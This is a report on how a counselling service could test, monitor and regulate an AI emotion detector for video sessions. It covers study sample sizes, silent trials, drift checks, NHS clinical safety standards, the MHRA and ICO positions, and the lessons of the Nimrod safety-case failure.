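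Recording a judgement before seeing the result reduces anchoring, but a counsellor can still change her mind for a bad reason. Participants in workshops described in the Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance* had this worry about software that advises psychiatrists, and thought psychiatrists early in their careers might be less able to challenge it. One group suggested extra mentoring by a senior colleague and positive self-evaluations from users as evidence that the risk was under control. Mentoring is a sensible safeguard, but self-evaluations are poor evidence because people rarely notice when a number has influenced them.

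The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, suggests a better approach, in which software could ask the professional to note what other information she relied on and flag the cases where she went against its output. On the figures above, more than half of all prompts would be false, so a counsellor who never overrules one is not assessing them.

Some groups face errors unrelated to how they express feelings. A slow internet connection blurs a client's video and breaks up the audio, and people with little money are more likely to have one. The service should compare results by connection quality as well as by sex, age, ethnicity, diagnosis and medication.

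Once the recordings exist, the company may want to use them to train its next model, and a manager may want to use them to rank counsellors by how distressed their clients look. A contract forbidding these uses is helpful, but it is not evidence that anyone obeys it. Stronger evidence would be that the software runs on the service's own equipment and deletes each recording when the call ends, and that an outside tester has tried and failed to recover a deleted recording.

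### Cheap tests first

Before testing anything, the service should ask its clients whether they would accept the detector. If most would refuse, a few weeks of interviews will have saved years of work. After that, each test is worth running only if the product has passed the earlier ones.

| Test | Result that should stop the project | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | The video platform distorts faces or voices enough to change the result | V3 |
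| Construct validity | The score follows something other than the client's distress | V3 |
| Accuracy against the interview | Sensitivity or specificity is below the agreed minimum | V3, STARD-AI |
| Results by group | One group does much worse than the others | STARD-AI |
| Silent trial | Too many ordinary calls give no usable result | STARD-AI |
| Use by counsellors | Counsellors follow wrong prompts | DECIDE-AI |
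| Comparison of outcomes | Clients do no better, or fewer of them return | CONSORT-AI |

V3 is a framework for testing digital measures. It separates verification (whether the sensor records correctly), analytical validation (whether the algorithm measures what it should from the signal) and clinical validation (whether the measurement is clinically meaningful in the intended patients). The other three frameworks are checklists for reporting studies. STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI covers small early trials in real care, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. They help a buyer see what researchers did, but none of them includes a pass mark, so a trial report can follow CONSORT-AI even if the product failed.

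### From the camera to the score

Video platforms alter the signal before the detector receives it. They compress the picture, blur the background and suppress noise, and a noise filter may remove a sigh or a sob. To test whether this affects the detector, the developer could record volunteers' conversations both directly, with a good camera and microphone, and as received over the platform at several connection speeds. If the detector gives different results for the two versions, the developer has to fix that first. The software should also give no result when it has too little data, much as Canvas Dx abstains in doubtful cases.

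To test construct validity, researchers could ask clients to watch parts of their own recording soon after the call and rate how distressed they had been at each moment. The detector's score should rise and fall with these ratings. Researchers should then look for other explanations of any agreement. If the detector predicts distress equally well from the counsellor's half of the call, it may be picking up the counsellor's softened voice, just as text models learned from the interviewer's questions in the DAIC-WOZ recordings. Researchers could also test the detector on clients who cry with relief and on severely depressed clients whose faces hardly move.

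A detector that relies mainly on the face would probably fail here, because facial expressions are only weakly related to what people feel. If it does fail, the service should stop, having spent little.

### How many clients an accuracy study needs

Suppose the developer expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives the number of severely distressed clients:

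n = 1.96² × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.05² ≈ 246

Only severely distressed clients count towards the estimate of sensitivity. If 10% of clients are severely distressed, the study must recruit about 2,460 people to include 246 who are. That is half the clients the service sees in a year. At half an hour each, the interviews alone would take 1,230 hours. The other 2,214 clients would allow a much more precise estimate of specificity, to within just over one percentage point if specificity is 90%.

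The service needs 246 distressed clients from each subgroup it wants to assess separately. Assessing men and women separately therefore takes about 4,920 recruits if the service sees equal numbers of each. For a group that makes up 5% of clients, ordinary recruitment would take 49,200 people, so researchers would have to recruit members of that group from other services.

Even then, the study could miss a serious gap. If the true sensitivity were 80% in one group and 70% in another, a study with 246 distressed clients in each would have about a one in four chance of finding no significant difference. The service should therefore look at how large the gap could plausibly be, because a non-significant result may only mean that the groups were small.

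Overall sensitivity also does not show how often the detector finds clients whom counsellors miss, which is the figure that matters most to the service. In the example, counsellors overlook 15 clients in every 1,000, and the detector finds five of them. To estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 86 overlooked clients and would have to interview about 5,700 people to find them. Few developers will want to pay for this, but a study that leaves it out cannot show that the detector adds anything to a competent counsellor's judgement.

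### Trying the detector in the service

An accuracy study can take place at several sites with good equipment. A silent trial then tests the detector on the service's own laptops, with its ordinary clients and their home connections. The service records the prompts that would have appeared, counts the calls with no usable result, and checks whether prompts would arrive before the call ends.

A silent trial raises an ethical problem if the software detects a suicidal client and nobody sees the result. The same-day interview largely solves it, since the second clinician can act on what the client says. If the service stops the interviews to save money, it needs another way to protect those clients.

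Next, counsellors try the detector on recorded assessments. For example, 24 counsellors could each judge 20 recordings, five of them with a deliberately wrong detector result, while another group judges the same recordings without the detector. The service would compare how often each group reaches the right judgement. It should include enough newly qualified counsellors to report their results separately. After that, a few counsellors could use the detector with real clients while a supervisor follows the calls closely.

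The comparison of outcomes needs far more clients. If counsellors identify 85% of distressed clients without the detector and 90% with it, a randomised trial needs about 680 distressed clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 10% of clients are distressed, the trial would have to enrol 13,600 clients, nearly three years' intake, so several services would have to run it together. The trial should also measure symptoms some months later.

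Instead of using the detector, a third group of clients should answer one private on-screen question ten minutes before the session ends: "How distressed are you right now?" If the question works as well as the detector, the service can stop paying for the detector.

### Three thousand sessions without harm

A company may point out that nobody has come to serious harm in all the sessions so far. What that is worth depends on the number of sessions. If the true rate of harm per session is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is roughly:

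p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 sessions without harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 100. To argue that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 sessions without harm. If one harm occurs, it needs about 4,750 sessions in total.

The calculation counts only the harms that somebody would have noticed. If the detector misses a client's distress and the client attempts suicide four days later, the session record shows no harm. To find such cases, the service would have to follow up every client for an agreed period, perhaps a month, and ask an independent clinician whether the detector contributed to any harm.

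Some clients come to harm in any counselling service, and the clinician will often be unsure whether the detector contributed. A randomised trial avoids that judgement, but it needs about 23,500 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 serious harms per 1,000 clients. No single service will recruit that many, so the safety case will have to rely on earlier warning signs, above all whether counsellors still ask about suicide as often as they did before the detector was introduced.

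### Drift, and when to switch it off

The service can watch for drift with little effort by counting prompts each month. On the figures above, about 17% of clients trigger a prompt, or 71 of the 417 clients in an average month. If only chance were at work, the count would fall between about 56 and 86 in most months. A sudden change might mean that the video platform has a new noise filter or that the company has updated its model.

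A steady count does not prove that the detector still works, because it could be missing more distressed clients while flagging more calm ones. The service therefore has to keep interviewing a random sample. With fifty interviews a month, it would find about 60 severely distressed clients in a year, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. This is slow, but a service that cannot manage even this many interviews cannot know whether its safety case still holds.

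The conditions for withdrawal belong in the case before launch, when nobody has a reason to defend the product. The service could suspend the detector if:

- a client comes to serious harm and the detector may have contributed
- the company changes the model, or the platform changes its video or sound processing, and nobody has repeated the relevant tests
- the number of prompts is outside its usual range for two months running
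- a year of interviews puts sensitivity below 70%
- counsellors ask about suicide less often than they did before launch

### NHS safety standards in 2026

The NHS already expects something close to this under two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the care organisations that use them. Under these standards, the manufacturer and the care organisation each appoint an experienced, registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and what has been done about them, and write a safety case report. The manufacturer's report can cover the detector in general, but only the counselling service can report on its own counsellors and clients.

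The standards' legal force is less clear than it should be. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is a weaker duty. The current versions date from 2018, but changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to be compulsory for both care bodies and IT suppliers.

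NHS England accepts that its clinical risk management standards do not deal adequately with the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them identified gaps, including in AI governance. They also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and better checks on compliance. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until the new versions arrive, a company could probably satisfy DCB0129 without publishing separate results for each patient group, so the service has to ask for them.

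A company that already follows ISO 14971 for device risk management still has to follow DCB0129, the NHS standard. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises developers and NHS buyers, says DCB0129 has obligations that ISO 14971 does not fully cover.

NHS buyers also use a questionnaire called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which has a section on clinical safety. A shorter version replaced the old one on 6 April 2026. It no longer requires the company's clinical safety officer to take NHS Digital's training, as the news site HTN reported in *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* (2026). For a product like this, the service should still ask what training the officer has had.

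### Device rules and data protection

The detector would almost certainly be a medical device, because it uses AI and the MHRA treats use in an NHS service as a sign of a medical purpose. A digital PHQ-9 questionnaire can fall outside the medical device rules if tests show that typical users can spot a wrong total and correct it without a calculator, but nobody can check the detector's distress score that way.

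Its risk class is harder to determine. A manufacturer can certify a class I device itself, but a class IIa device needs approval from an independent body. Software that estimates the probability of a mental health condition, or of closely related symptoms, may belong in class IIa if professionals rely on it as "decisive information" when choosing care. A manufacturer who thinks professionals don't rely on it this way must have evidence of that before sale and keep checking afterwards. The anchoring tests therefore also have a legal use, because the company will struggle to defend a class I label if counsellors often follow wrong prompts.

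The MHRA last revised this guidance in July 2026, changing only an example about software that transcribes consultations. The British Standards Institution is due to publish a standard on clinical studies of digital mental health products in early 2027. According to the MHRA, it will cover control groups, samples, safety measures and length of follow-up. Manufacturers must already report serious incidents involving their devices, and patients and staff can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card website.

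In September 2026, an independent commission proposed that new medical AI models should start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and earn fuller authorisation through their results. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement and a public way to look up safety information about a device, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has promised a formal response to these recommendations. Staged authorisation would suit the detector well, provided that products with no evidence of construct validity were excluded even from the supervised stage.

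The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is the most sceptical of the three bodies. In October 2022 it warned organisations to assess the risks of emotion analysis technologies before using them. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, said in the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022) that "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the ICO had yet to see any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements.

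The ICO has not softened its view since. Its later strategy, *Where we will focus*, calls the science behind such systems "highly contested". In February 2026, its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* said that the law should specify more precisely when organisations may infer emotions. The consultation was about policing, but the ICO's concerns apply at least as much to patients. The response also cites a survey in which 40% of people were uncomfortable with technology that predicts their emotional state.

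However, the ICO does not seem to have turned its warning into detailed rules. Its *Biometric data guidance* is about recognising people, and is under review. Its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (March 2026) reports work on recruitment, policing and large AI models but nothing specific to emotion detection. The counselling service therefore has a four-year-old warning and general data protection law to work from. It should carry out a data protection impact assessment and expect to explain why asking the client would not be enough.

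### If the buyer were a school

A school has no equivalent of DCB0160. The NHS standards cover manufacturers of health IT and organisations that provide care, so nobody would require the school to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log or write a safety case. An NHS employer would still have these duties if its team saw pupils in the school, but a school that employed its own counsellor would not.

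Device law could also stop applying if the company sold the same detector to schools for "pupil well-being" and avoided any mention of illness, because there would be no NHS use to suggest a medical purpose. Data protection law would still apply. In 2022 the ICO called behavioural analysis in early education a "significant, if distant, concern", which gives a head teacher little help in deciding whether to sign a contract.

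The evidence would also have to be collected again, because the top claim covers only adults. Suppose 5% of pupils at a first counselling appointment are severely distressed. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would require about 4,920 pupils. If a typical school has 50 first appointments a year, about 100 schools would have to take part for a year. At the same sensitivity and specificity as before, only 30% of prompts would be correct.

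The list of hazards would also grow. A prompt might reach a teacher or parent before the pupil is ready to talk, and a record of "severe distress" might influence how staff treat her for years. A school counsellor may also work alone, without the clinical colleagues whom a counsellor in an NHS service can consult.

A school that still wants the detector could ask the company for its DCB0129 documents, and ask the local NHS mental health service for young people to lend a clinician as safety officer. The school should not buy the detector if either refuses. Teachers can also use online resources from the MHRA and NHS England on choosing digital mental health products and reporting problems with them. These may help a school reject a bad product, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

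### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the case was worse than useless. Its writers assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They left over 40% of the hazards open and rated the kind of fire that probably destroyed the aircraft as improbable.

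Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees the same danger in safety cases generally. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away anything else. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. A counselling service could easily make the Nimrod mistake on a smaller scale by treating 300 uneventful sessions as proof that its emotion detector is safe.

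The Alan Turing Institute also concedes that an assurance case can take a lot of time and staff. In its workshops, neither of the two groups that tried to build one finished, partly because time was short and the method was new to them. Of the 15 people who answered a survey afterwards, 13 agreed that the method would help to identify ethical risks, but one policy-maker pointed out that many equality assessments are "little more than a tickbox exercise". A developer thought the method's openness would make it hard to compare cases from different manufacturers. The institute suggests templates, which would make comparison easier but would also make it easier to fill in the boxes without thinking.

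The usual response to these criticisms is to require independent review. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to read the main reports or otherwise check the work. For the detector, independence should mean that the reviewer can see the raw results, gets the same fee whatever she concludes, and can stop the launch. She should also reproduce at least one important figure herself, because doing so would require her to read the report.

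For each important claim, the service also records the best reason to doubt it and what evidence would settle the matter. For example, counsellors may have overruled wrong prompts in the tests only because researchers were watching. The service can test this by checking how often they overrule prompts six months after launch.

Another objection is that a client who hides her distress from the counsellor will probably also hide it from the second clinician a few hours later. The study would then record her as calm, and if the detector correctly flagged her distress, the study would count that as a false positive. The service has no good answer. It should record the objection in the safety case as unanswered and should not let the company advertise that the detector finds hidden distress, even though that is the main reason a counsellor would want it.
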